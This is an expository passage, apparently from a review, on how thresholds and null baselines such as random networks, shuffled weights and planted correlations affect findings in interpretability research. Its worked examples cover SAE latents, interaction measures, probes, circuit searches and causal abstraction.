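In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected correlations in collections of text. They ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of an SAE's latents were active anywhere in each document. They then searched for pairs of latents with a high NPMI whose labels had a similarity below 0.2, to exclude obvious links such as "dog" and "pet". The NPMI threshold was 0.6 for real data and 0.8 in tests with planted correlations.

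They preferred NPMI to conditional probability because it accounts for how common each latent is. They also found it hard to choose a conditional probability threshold that separated the interesting pairs, because so many pairs scored high. They later confirmed that the pairs found with NPMI also had high conditional probabilities. This shows that the findings don't depend on a single score, but not how they change with the threshold.

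As a null baseline, Jiang and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of sufficiently common latents. They wrote new labels for both latents in each pair, asked a language model which documents matched each label, and recalculated NPMI from its answers. Most random pairs scored low. The pairs from the search generally scored higher than the random pairs, and also scored higher than pairs proposed by a language model and by a standard topic model.

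These 100 pairs show what a typical pair looks like, but the search selects extreme pairs from the roughly 1.9 billion that the SAE's 61,521 labelled latents can form. Two rare latents can reach a high NPMI by sharing a single document by chance. Suppose each appears in five of 5,000 documents and they share one. Their NPMI is 0.62, enough to pass the threshold for real data. If 1,000 independent latents were this rare, about 2,500 of their pairs would share a document by chance.

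The filter for dissimilar labels makes this worse because it removes many real associations but few coincidences. A minimum frequency for every latent would remove most of these coincidences. The closest null baseline would be to shuffle each latent's documents and rerun the whole search, which would show how many pairs pass when no associations exist.

The tests with planted correlations check for the opposite error, missing a real association. In one test, Jiang and colleagues added ten Croatian texts full of emojis to 990 ordinary documents, and the search recovered the link between the language and the emojis. In a larger collection where such texts made up 1% of the total, a language model given the documents directly detected the link in only one of ten batches.

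Their most convincing result came from testing a correlation with an experiment. In the training data for Tulu-3, an open language model, latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with a latent for "hope" in the responses, because the answers to maths problems contained the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for coding questions. A related Llama model never used it.

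Whether a correlation is spurious can also depend on what it is used to show. In the Pile, a large public text collection, latents for questions and answers appeared with latents for software because the collection includes many pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. This correlation is a correct finding about the data, but it would be spurious as evidence that the model's processing of questions depends on its processing of software.

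### Opposites by chance

Thresholds on cosine similarity have a different null baseline, because random directions are rarely exactly orthogonal. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, which gives a standard deviation of 1/48, or 0.021. A cosine of −0.10 is 4.8 standard deviations below zero, and the chance that a random pair falls below it is about 1 in 1.3 million.

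A dictionary of 73,728 latents, 32 for each dimension, has 2.7 billion pairs. Even if every direction were random, about 2,000 of those pairs would have a cosine similarity below −0.10, and about 10 would fall below −0.12. Lowering the threshold by 0.02 therefore reduces the number of chance opposites by a factor of about 200.

Even these figures are probably too low for a real SAE. Random directions use all 2,304 dimensions equally, but a model's activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along most. An SAE learns directions that reconstruct those activations, so its latents tend to concentrate in the dimensions where activations vary most. Random directions in fewer dimensions tend to have larger cosines between them, both positive and negative. With only two dimensions, more than one random pair in ten has a cosine below −0.9.

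If the latents' directions were spread as widely as random ones in 1,000 dimensions, the standard deviation would rise to 0.032 and the expected numbers would change as follows:

| Threshold | Random directions in 2,304 dimensions | Random directions in 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | about 2,000 | about 2.1 million |
| −0.12 | about 10 | about 190,000 |
| −0.15 | fewer than 0.001 | about 2,500 |

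The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, and the right number depends on the model and layer. Real dictionaries can also differ from random ones in the other direction. If all the latents share a common component, every cosine shifts upwards and fewer pairs are strongly negative. A better baseline would draw random directions with the same average and the same uneven spread as the real dictionary. (Training an SAE on a random network, which a later section covers, is a stricter test.)

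A cosine of −0.10 also corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees, so the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Calling them opposites would overstate the relation even if every such pair were real.

The angle between two latents also doesn't show how often or how strongly they are active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure how much two latents reinforce or cancel each other in an SAE's reconstruction. They multiply the latents' cosine, the fraction of tokens on which both are active, and the average product of their activations on those tokens. If that average product is 4, a pair with a cosine of −0.5 that is active together on 1% of tokens scores −0.02. With the same average product, a pair with a cosine of −0.1 that is active together on 20% of tokens scores −0.08, four times as much. Two latents that are never active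 together score zero, whatever their angle. The measure describes only the reconstruction, so interactions in the model's output need separate tests.

### Opposites that are probably real

Some pairs of features are opposed far too strongly for chance to explain. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that these were a by-product of training, since an SAE is supposed to learn latents that are rarely active. Sun and colleagues found that many of them come in antipodal pairs, which point in nearly opposite directions.

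Each latent in an SAE has two directions. The encoder direction determines when the latent becomes active, and the decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction. The antipodality score of latent i uses both:

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(enc_i, enc_j) · cos(dec_i, dec_j).

If latent i has a partner whose encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine of −0.95 with its own, latent i's score is 0.90. If the directions were random, even the best partner in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the size Sun and colleagues mainly used, would typically give a score below 0.01.

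The score was strongly correlated with activation density. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, in several layers, and with two different methods of enforcing sparsity in the SAEs. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 would change how many latents count as antipodal, but chance would be a poor explanation for the latents selected at either threshold.

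The formula is ambiguous because the product of two cosines is positive whether both are negative or both are positive. Near-duplicate latents with cosines of 0.95 would score 0.90, so a high score alone can't distinguish opposites from near-duplicates. Sun and colleagues plotted the cosines and found that the score approached 1 only when both were close to −1, so their highest-scoring pairs are opposites. The ambiguity matters more for lower scores, and requiring both cosines to be negative would remove it.

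An SAE has reason to learn such pairs because a latent's activation can't be negative. One latent can represent only one side of a quantity that varies in both directions, so the SAE needs two to represent both sides. The pair is then evidence of a single signed quantity in the model, and the split into two opposing latents comes from the SAE's architecture.

To test whether the directions behind dense latents belong to the model, Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by those latents from the layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents didn't cause this drop. If dense latents were only an artifact of SAE training, new ones should have appeared in the remaining space. Dense latents also didn't disappear with longer training.

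Some pairs also affect what the model does. One pair in layer 25 closely tracked the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. Ablating the direction of one of the pair's latents changed the entropy much more than ablating randomly chosen latents did.

Another pair, in layer 12, shows that opposite directions don't have to mean opposite concepts. In one text, one latent was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, they were active on healthcare and a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered the model towards either latent, its output moved towards whatever that latent had tracked in the same document. A language model judged the result unclear in only 4% of cases when comparing the output with examples from that document, but in 71% when the examples came from other documents. Sun and colleagues suggest that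 such pairs track which idea is currently active. A pipeline that labelled this pair "casino" and "buyer" and declared them opposites would misread their meaning, even though their directions are opposite.

The evidence is weaker for what most dense latents represent. Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of them and think some may be noisy mixtures of rarer signals. They sorted latents into types using thresholds chosen for illustration. For example, a latent counts as tracking position if its rank correlation with the distance from a text boundary is above 0.4 or below -0.4. For latents that respond to nouns, verbs and other meaningful words, the threshold is an area under the ROC curve of 0.75, and many of these latents score only about 0.8. A slightly stricter threshold could remove many latents from that type without changing the antipodal pairs.

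## How thresholds declare interactions

Two latents that are often active together may still affect the output independently. They interact only if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If each of two parts of a model or its input can be present (1) or absent (0), researchers can run all four combinations and calculate

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0),

where f is the output. The result is zero when the separate effects simply add up. If the output is A AND B, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If it is A OR B, the case in which ACDC lost an edge, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

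### The scale of the output

The same model can have an interaction on one output scale and none on another. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gives these outputs:

| Parts present | Logit | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |
| A only | 2 | 0.88 |
| B only | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both | 4 | 0.98 |
| Interaction | 0 | −0.28 |

Each part adds 2 to the logit, whether or not the other is present. But a probability can't exceed 1, so the second part has less room to raise it. Two parts can also interact in logits but not in probability. If the probability is 0.5 with neither part, 0.7 with either one alone and 0.9 with both, each part adds 0.2 and there is no interaction. The corresponding logits are 0, 0.85 and 2.20, so the two parts together add 0.50 more than the sum of their separate effects.

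In both examples, a pipeline with a threshold of 0.1 would declare an interaction on one scale but not the other. Researchers therefore have to state the scale when they claim an interaction. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) measures interactions in logits or, for insurance claims, in the logarithm of the claim rate, because insurers' pricing formulas are additive on that scale.

### Spurious interactions in additive data

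Gao and Sun study models that make predictions from tables of data. To measure the interaction between two inputs, they set the inputs to each pair of values on a grid and average the model's predictions over real data rows. They then subtract the mean of each grid row and column, which leaves the pair's interaction pattern. On a two-by-two grid, each cell of the pattern is plus or minus a quarter of the four-term formula's value.

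They generated 20,000 rows from sin x₆ + 0.5x₇² + 0.5x₈ plus noise, so no two inputs interact. They then trained two neural networks of the same design on separate thirds of the data. One rule kept a pair if the second network reproduced significantly more than a quarter of the pattern's strength in the first, and more than a quarter of the typical strength across all pairs. Averaged over 20 runs, it kept:

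| Inputs | Possible pairs | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 16 |
| 30 | 435 | 146 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 403 |

About a third of all possible pairs passed, and every one was spurious. The rule's correction for multiple testing did not prevent this, because it limits false claims that a pattern recurs in the second network, and these patterns did recur.

Comparing two separately trained networks cancels out random errors on average, because the noise in one set of rows is unrelated to the noise in the other. It doesn't remove errors that the training method makes every time. Gao and Sun illustrate this with a small decision tree. Suppose the true output is ax₁ + bx₂, where each input is 1 or −1, and the tree splits on x₂ only where x₁ = 1. It correctly predicts a + b and a − b on that side, but predicts −a for both cases on the other. Its interaction is

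(a + b) − (a − b) − (−a) + (−a) = 2b,

although the true interaction is zero. Every tree of this shape makes the same error on every sample, so the error replicates perfectly. The neural networks had smooth interaction patterns, and their errors closely matched as well.

These shared errors were tiny, with the median false pair reproducing a pattern only 0.16% as large as the standard deviation of the predictions. The rule couldn't exclude such pairs because it compared each pair with the others, and without real interactions all the effects were tiny. On ten benchmark functions with real interactions, only 2% of the pairs it listed were false, so testing the rule only on those functions would have given no reason to distrust it.

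Dividing an interaction by the pair's total effect causes a similar problem. The widely used H² statistic is the share of a pair's combined variation that comes from their interaction. Suppose a fitted model is 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + 0.001x₃x₄, where the last term is an error. The real interaction has an H² of 1/101, because x₁ also has a large individual effect. The error has an H² of 1, because x₃ and x₄ have no other effect in the model. Any threshold between those values keeps the error and drops the real interaction.

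### A minimum effect size

Gao and Sun's method, LENS, adds a minimum effect size to the comparison of two models. If r₁ and r₂ are a pair's patterns in the first and second models, the share of r₁ that the second model reproduces is

θ = ⟨r₁, r₂⟩ / ‖r₁‖²,

where ⟨r₁, r₂⟩ is the average product of matching cells and ‖r₁‖ is the strength of the first pattern. LENS keeps the pair if the reproduced strength, θ‖r₁‖, is significantly above the largest of three values: a quarter of ‖r₁‖, a quarter of the typical strength across pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the first model's predictions.

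In data on French motor insurance, vehicle age and brand had the strongest interaction of the 36 pairs, at 0.151. The second model reproduced 78% of it, or 0.118, well above the required 0.038. Vehicle age and region ranked fifth, at 0.060, so a rule that kept the top five pairs would have included it, but the second model reproduced only 3% of that pattern. Each model had learned regional corrections for new cars based on a few hundred to a few thousand cars per region, and the two models' corrections didn't match.

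Gao and Sun also varied the minimum effect size, using both neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees:

| Minimum effect size | Additive runs with a spurious pair: networks | Additive runs with a spurious pair: trees | Real interactions found: networks | Real interactions found: trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
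| 2% | 7% | 6% | 100% | 91% |
| 3% | 2% | 0% | 88% | 82% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 64% |

The real interactions in the last two columns are those worth at least 2% of the function's standard deviation, which favours a minimum effect size of 2%. When Gao and Sun counted interactions down to 1%, LENS found 76% to 81% of them. Changing the significance level from 0.01 to 0.2 altered none of the lists from the simulated data. With thousands of test rows, almost every pair was clearly above or below the minimum effect size, so that minimum mattered far more than the significance level.

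LENS misses weak interactions by design, and it also misses some that involve three inputs. For example, if the output is x₁x₂x₃ and each input averages zero, averaging over the third input cancels the effect of the other two, and every pair looks additive. Correlated inputs cause false positives. When two inputs were noisy copies of the pair that really interacted, the tree models returned the true pair and two false ones in 19 of 20 runs. The trained models do contain the two false interactions, so these are spurious only as claims about the data.

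The method also needs two models trained on separate data. Training them takes little compute for an insurance table but is rarely practical for a large language model.

### Groups of neurons built on six edges

In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher looks for joint effects inside a network using directed simplicial complexes, which extend a graph from pairs of neurons to larger groups. An edge from A to B means that suppressing A changes B. A triangle (A, B, C) means that suppressing A and B together changes C, and it can be added only if the edges from A to B, A to C and B to C are already in the complex. Larger groups also require all their smaller parts to be in the complex, so one missing edge rules out every group that would include it.

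Bleher tested small networks that sort points on a plane into four quadrants. For one trained network with seven hidden neurons, on inputs from one quadrant, a threshold of p = 0.01 gave 24 edges and 196 larger groups. The Bonferroni threshold, which divides 0.01 by the number of candidates, was 0.00024 for the 42 possible edges. It left 18 edges and 62 larger groups. The loss of 134 larger groups came entirely from losing six edges, which all involved the same neuron and had p-values between 0.0009 and 0.0054.

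Several of the six edges are probably real but weak, since 42 tests with nothing to find would produce, on average, fewer than one p-value below 0.01. The edges' tests are related, though, because they share a neuron. The count of larger groups also exaggerates the evidence, since (A, B, C) and (B, A, C) count as two triangles but rest on the same joint suppression of A and B.

In networks that Bleher designed by hand, no p-value fell between the two thresholds, so the correction made no difference, but requiring a minimum effect size did. Without a minimum, the complexes had 28 to 90 edges and larger groups in total, and some were still growing as Bleher added inputs. Any minimum from 0.1% to 20% of a neuron's usual variation gave the same complexes, with totals of 6 to 16. Networks with random weights produced complexes of comparable size. For one of the two network designs, five of the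 twelve random-weight complexes were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant, so size is not evidence of learning.

A triangle in such a complex is also not an interaction as defined here. The test measures whether suppressing A and B together changes C, but doesn't compare this with their separate effects. If C = A + B, suppressing both changes C even though the interaction is zero. The method can also miss a real interaction. In one hand-designed network, a neuron combines two others like an AND gate, but neither of those two affects the other, so there is no edge between them and the method never tests the triangle. Bleher acknowledges both problems and suggests a test that compares joint and separate effects.

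### Claims that interactions are sparse

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, argue that a few interactions can explain a network's response to an input. They divide the input into about ten parts, such as words or image patches, and run the network with every combination of parts masked. The basic formula for the AND effect of a set of parts S is

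I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are unmasked, and the sum runs over every subset T of S. For two parts, this is the four-term formula. OR effects apply when at least one part of a set is unmasked. Ten parts give 2,048 possible effects.

Zhang and colleagues tested image, language and 3D-shape models and found that each model had an average of between 10.2 and 79.1 salient effects per input. They counted an effect as salient if it exceeded 2% of the average change in output between a fully masked input and a complete one. They give no counts for other thresholds. Their theoretical upper bound on the count is M/(ηε), where ε is the threshold, M depends on the average outputs at each level of masking, and η measures how little positive and negative effects cancel. For a given η, halving ε at least doubles the bound, though the actual count might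 change much less.

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), in the same line of work, uses a different threshold and calls an interaction salient if its effect exceeds 5% of the strongest one. If the strongest effect is 2.0 and 60 others are each 0.15, the threshold is 0.10 and all 61 interactions are salient. If the strongest were 4.0, the threshold would be 0.20 and only that interaction would be salient, although the other 60 hadn't changed. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) reports about 21.8 salient interactions per image of a handwritten digit and 45.6 per image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but such counts are comparable only when the thresholds are comparable.

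The extraction method also favours short lists. Many combinations of AND and OR effects can reproduce the same outputs, and *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) chooses the combination with the smallest total absolute effect. For example, reproducing A OR B takes three AND effects (1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for the pair) but only one OR effect. Zhang and colleagues use a similar objective and acknowledge that it encourages sparsity.

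They also count the effects of single parts as interactions. A purely additive network with ten inputs could therefore have ten salient "interactions", a count close to the lowest average they report.

The better evidence for sparsity is that the 100 strongest effects reproduced the outputs for all the masked versions almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.997. Random noise wouldn't look this sparse either. If 1,024 effects were independent draws from one bell curve, about 87% would exceed 5% of the strongest. But an untrained network isn't random noise in this sense, and it could also have few salient effects if it responds almost additively to masking. Zhang and colleagues give no counts for untrained networks. They followed an image model through training and found that complex interactions weakened at first and strengthened later. This suggests that training changes the interactions,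 but because they report relative strengths, it's unclear whether training makes interactions sparse.

A threshold can also make interactions seem to appear and disappear during training. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) track which interactions change as a language model is fine-tuned, and cite a typical count of 50 to 150 per input. They call an interaction "removed" if the original model had it and the current one doesn't, and "preserved" only if it was there at every step. An interaction that drops out of the set once and then returns therefore counts as "newly emerged", and weak interactions are the most likely to drop out and return. That could partly explain why the removed and newly emerged interactions mostly looked like noise, but not why most removals came early in fine-tuning.

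## What probes and circuit searches find in untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found activity in parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional scenes. The analysis tested thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels, without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

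*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any case in which a full analysis pipeline returns an explanation for a system that lacks the relevant mechanism. Such a system is easy to build in AI, because a network with random weights has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model from Google, and extracted the main directions in which each layer's activations varied. Some of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. The researchers did not correct for multiple tests, to mirror the salmon study, and they expect a correction would remove these correlations.

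A correction doesn't help when a random network scores far above chance, because the score will pass any test against chance, however strict the threshold.

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore replaces chance with a null baseline of random networks. Researchers run the whole pipeline on the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a classifier. They then randomise the network B times, rerun the pipeline each time, and compute

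p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were just another random network, it and the B random networks would all be equally likely to rank first. With B = 20, the trained network would rank first by chance with probability 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 random networks are enough for a finding to pass at the 5% level. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, and a finding can pass at the 5% level even if four random networks match it, since 5/101 is 0.0495.

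The paper's claim that no dead-salmon results can remain after full randomisation is slightly too strong, because at the 5% level up to one random network in 20 will still pass. The test also covers only one comparison at a time. A Bonferroni correction for testing all 12 layers of the standard version of BERT would lower the threshold to 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 random networks. Applying the same correction to GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would require about 650,000. The test is therefore better suited to a single score for a whole circuit than to separate scores for its edges.

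### Probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from a network's activations. If the probe does better than guessing, they often conclude that the network represents what the label describes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with B = 100 in each.

For the first task, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a probe on each layer to predict whether the review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. A pipeline would therefore classify every layer as representing sentiment if its threshold were set at chance, but no layer if the threshold were set using the random networks.

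Some arithmetic shows how a random network can do so well. Suppose a review has n words, c_w is the number of times word w appears, and v_w is the word's vector. The average vector is (1/n) Σ c_w v_w, and a linear probe with weights a turns it into

(1/n) Σ c_w (a · v_w).

The probe can therefore give each word its own weight, a · v_w, such as a negative weight for "terrible". BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so even if the vectors are random, the probe can give almost any 768 words any weights. Later layers mix the words' vectors together, but the residual stream preserves much of each word's original vector.

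The sentiment result shows that accuracy above chance was poor evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. BERT may still have learned something, because the trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they performed equally well.

The second task was to label each word in 500 sentences with its part of speech. The probes were most accurate in BERT's middle layers, as earlier work had found. Only the probes on those layers beat the probes on random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can learn that "the" is a determiner from any vector that identifies the word. A trained network's middle layers could plausibly help with a word like "watch", which can be a noun or a verb depending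 on context.

In the third task, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning the probe accounted for nearly half the variation in location. At the output of the last random layer, R² was lower, at about 0.38. The probe did better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, and the researchers conclude that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in its embeddings.

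The result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than a gap of 25 standard deviations makes it seem. The standard deviation here is the spread among random networks, which may be very small. If it were 0.002, for example, 25 standard deviations would be an R² difference of only 0.05. Random layers also degrade the information they receive, so a trained layer that merely passed the embeddings along intact would score 0.45, above the random networks' 0.38, without adding any knowledge of geography. The later layers would also have to score above 0.45 to show that they add something.

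### Circuit searches on scrambled networks

When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, they ran an early version of this check on circuits to test whether a search would find a circuit for a behaviour that the network doesn't have. They shuffled each layer's query, key and value matrices along the head dimension, along with the biases of any MLP blocks, rather than drawing new weights. Shuffling disrupts the model's behaviour but leaves other properties, such as the average size of the activations in each layer, about the same.

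Faithfulness is hard to measure in a scrambled network, which has almost no performance to reproduce. The usual formula divides by the gap between the full network's scores on normal and altered prompts, and that gap is close to zero. If those scores are 0.02 and 0.01, a circuit that scores 0.05 has a faithfulness of 400%, although none of the three scores is meaningfully different from zero. Measuring KL divergence from the scrambled network's own output could also mislead, because if the altered prompts barely change that output, even an empty circuit will look nearly perfect. Conmy and colleagues avoided both problems by measuring how closely each circuit in the scrambled network matched the output of the original trained network.

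One experiment compared ACDC with two other methods: HISP, which ranks components using gradients, and Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over them. The model was small, with two layers of eight attention heads, no MLP blocks and 305 edges. Its task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". All three methods came much closer to the original output in the trained network than in a scrambled version of it, so their results depended on what the network had learned.

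However, HISP and Subnetwork Probing also made progress on the scrambled network when they replaced deleted activations with zeros. Subnetwork Probing also made some progress when it replaced them with values from altered prompts. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

Another explanation is that the searches were removing noise. A scrambled head adds meaningless output to the residual stream, so deleting it can bring the predictions closer to the original model's, even if what remains can't do the task. Setting the head's output to zero would help more than replacing it with activations from another prompt, which would still add noise. This fits another of their observations, that zeros generally gave a closer match in both the trained and the scrambled networks. If zeros improve the score even where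 there is no circuit, that improvement is not evidence of a better circuit.

These comparisons were plots of fit against circuit size, with no p-value. Rerunning a search on many random networks can also be slow. At the speeds Bhaskar and colleagues measured on GPT-2 small, 20 reruns would take more than four days with ACDC and seven minutes with EAP.

### Many explanations with or without training

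A random network can also help show whether training is the reason a network has so many explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in one small XOR network. They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could be carrying out each step. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, with 159 possible assignments of steps to neurons.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the two hidden layers from two neurons each to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of assignments from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

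Some of these explanations differ very little. In another XOR network, two of the algorithms that fit were "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", which are logically equivalent. They used the same pairs of neurons and differed only in whether a neuron's high value meant true or false. Even so, each algorithm could use either of two neurons for one of its steps, so the algorithm's location was ambiguous under both descriptions.

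Méloux and colleagues suspected that incomplete training might explain the multiple matching algorithms, but stricter training reduced their number only modestly. They also found multiple explanations in untrained, randomly initialised networks that happened to compute a logic gate. They give no counts for these networks, so readers can't tell whether training raises or lowers the number of explanations.

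*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this result as a failure on random networks, but it differs from the failure in the salmon study. These networks did compute the gate, so there was a mechanism to find. The result shows that the search can't narrow the candidates to a single explanation, but it doesn't show that the search finds explanations where no mechanism exists.

### Causal abstraction

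Matching an algorithm to a network in this way is called causal abstraction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested it on networks that can't do the task. One of their algorithms for the indirect object task uses a single internal variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then answers with the other name. If a sentence names John first and Mary second, and Mary then hands over the milk, the variable is "second" and the answer is John.

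To check whether a network uses this variable, researchers replace the part of its activations that supposedly holds the variable with the value from a sentence in which the first person gives. If the network works like the algorithm, its answer should switch from John to Mary. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%.

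The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map. This invertible function rewrites the activations in new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. Most studies use linear maps, which amount to rotating or reflecting the activations. Sutter and colleagues also tried small neural networks as non-linear maps.

Sutter and colleagues proved that some map will align any algorithm perfectly with any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that never occurs when the network runs normally, so the map can always assign that combination to an activation that gives the right answer. Enough activations are available because there are only countably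 many possible combinations, while uncountably many activations lead to each output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof doesn't show whether training would find such a map.

In their experiments, training found maps that worked even for networks that can't do the task, which the proof doesn't cover. On the indirect object task, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model started to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every step. No threshold on IIA could separate the trained model from the random one, because both scored close to the maximum.

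With a linear map, IIA roughly followed the model's ability at the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues could not justify the preference formally. IIA with a linear map also sometimes exceeded the model's task accuracy, which suggests that the map can learn part of the task itself.

In the main experiments on the indirect object task, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still aligned perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well. The map for the random model had apparently relied on particular names.

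Testing a map on new data may not always be enough to show that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also used a task in which a network has to decide whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. The vectors were random, so the test vectors were almost certainly new, yet the best of five runs scored over 80% on a random network. The map was trained on over a million examples and had probably learned to compare the vectors itself, which would mean the algorithm was in the map rather than in the network.

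### Choosing a null baseline

Random networks are only one option. The right null baseline depends on the claim, because each leaves different parts of the model intact:

| Null baseline | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and data | Does the finding require any training? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Architecture, data and embeddings | Do the layers do better than random ones? |
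| One block random | The rest of the model | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Shuffled weights | The typical size of weights and activations | Does the arrangement of the weights matter? |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the finding depend on particular neurons or directions? |
| Shuffled labels | The model and its activations | Is the link with the labels stronger than chance? |
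| Early checkpoint | Architecture and some of the training | Did the finding appear later in training? |

The same finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. A sentiment probe on a random BERT would probably pass the shuffled-label test, because the words in film reviews predict their real labels, and the probe's accuracy falls to about 50% when researchers shuffle those labels. This test would have caught the salmon error, but it can't show that a network learned anything.

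Other combinations of method and control can't produce a positive result. Rotating the activations doesn't affect an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can rotate its weights to match. All B rotated versions score the same as the original, so p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1, whatever the model has learned. Rotation is more useful for checking a claim about an individual neuron, since it mixes that neuron with all the others.

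Earlier checkpoints don't fit the formula well, because they are stages of one training run rather than independent draws. A checkpoint just before the final one will score almost the same as the trained model, even if the finding took most of training to develop. Plotting the score against training steps avoids this problem. Sutter and colleagues used such a plot to show that the scores of linear maps tracked the model's ability.

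Full randomisation has the opposite weakness of changing too much at once. A trained network can differ from random ones in the size and spread of its activations as well as in its mechanisms, and either difference could produce a low p-value. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights, which reduces this problem by keeping the typical size of activations about the same.

Some baselines require less computation than others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that shuffling labels, rotating activations or randomising one block takes at most one run of the model and no retraining. Researchers still have to repeat the analysis on each version, which is quick for a linear probe but slower for an alignment map that needs a million training examples.

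### Structure that is real but not learned

Structure in a random network can be real. BERT's random layers do contain part-of-speech information, which a linear probe can read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and warns against concluding that layers that fail the test contain no such information. The test measures how much the trained model adds to what the words and the architecture already provide.

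Whether a finding is spurious therefore depends on the claim. A linear probe can read parts of speech from layer 1 of both trained and random networks, so showing that BERT computes them there requires the probe to do better on the trained network than on the random ones.

A trained model may also use structure that it didn't have to learn, such as the word identities in its residual stream. A probe for word identity could fail the random-network test even though ablating that information would ruin the model's output. A probe can also pass the test by reading something the model learned but doesn't use for the task. Researchers need ablation to find out whether the model uses the information a probe reads.

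Probes on random and trained networks can also reach the same accuracy in different ways. A random BERT gives "terrible" and "dreadful" unrelated vectors, so a probe has to learn each word separately. A trained BERT may place the two words close together because they have similar meanings, but probes on the two models could still be equally accurate on ordinary reviews. Testing them on reviews whose opinion words never appeared in the probes' training data would distinguish the two cases, much as new names did for the indirect object task.

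## What feature dictionaries find without learned structure

Researchers have applied the random-network test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in two ways. Some randomise the model and train an ordinary SAE on its activations, while others keep the trained model and fix part of the SAE at random values. If the usual quality scores barely change in either case, we can't conclude from a high score that the latents reflect anything the model learned.

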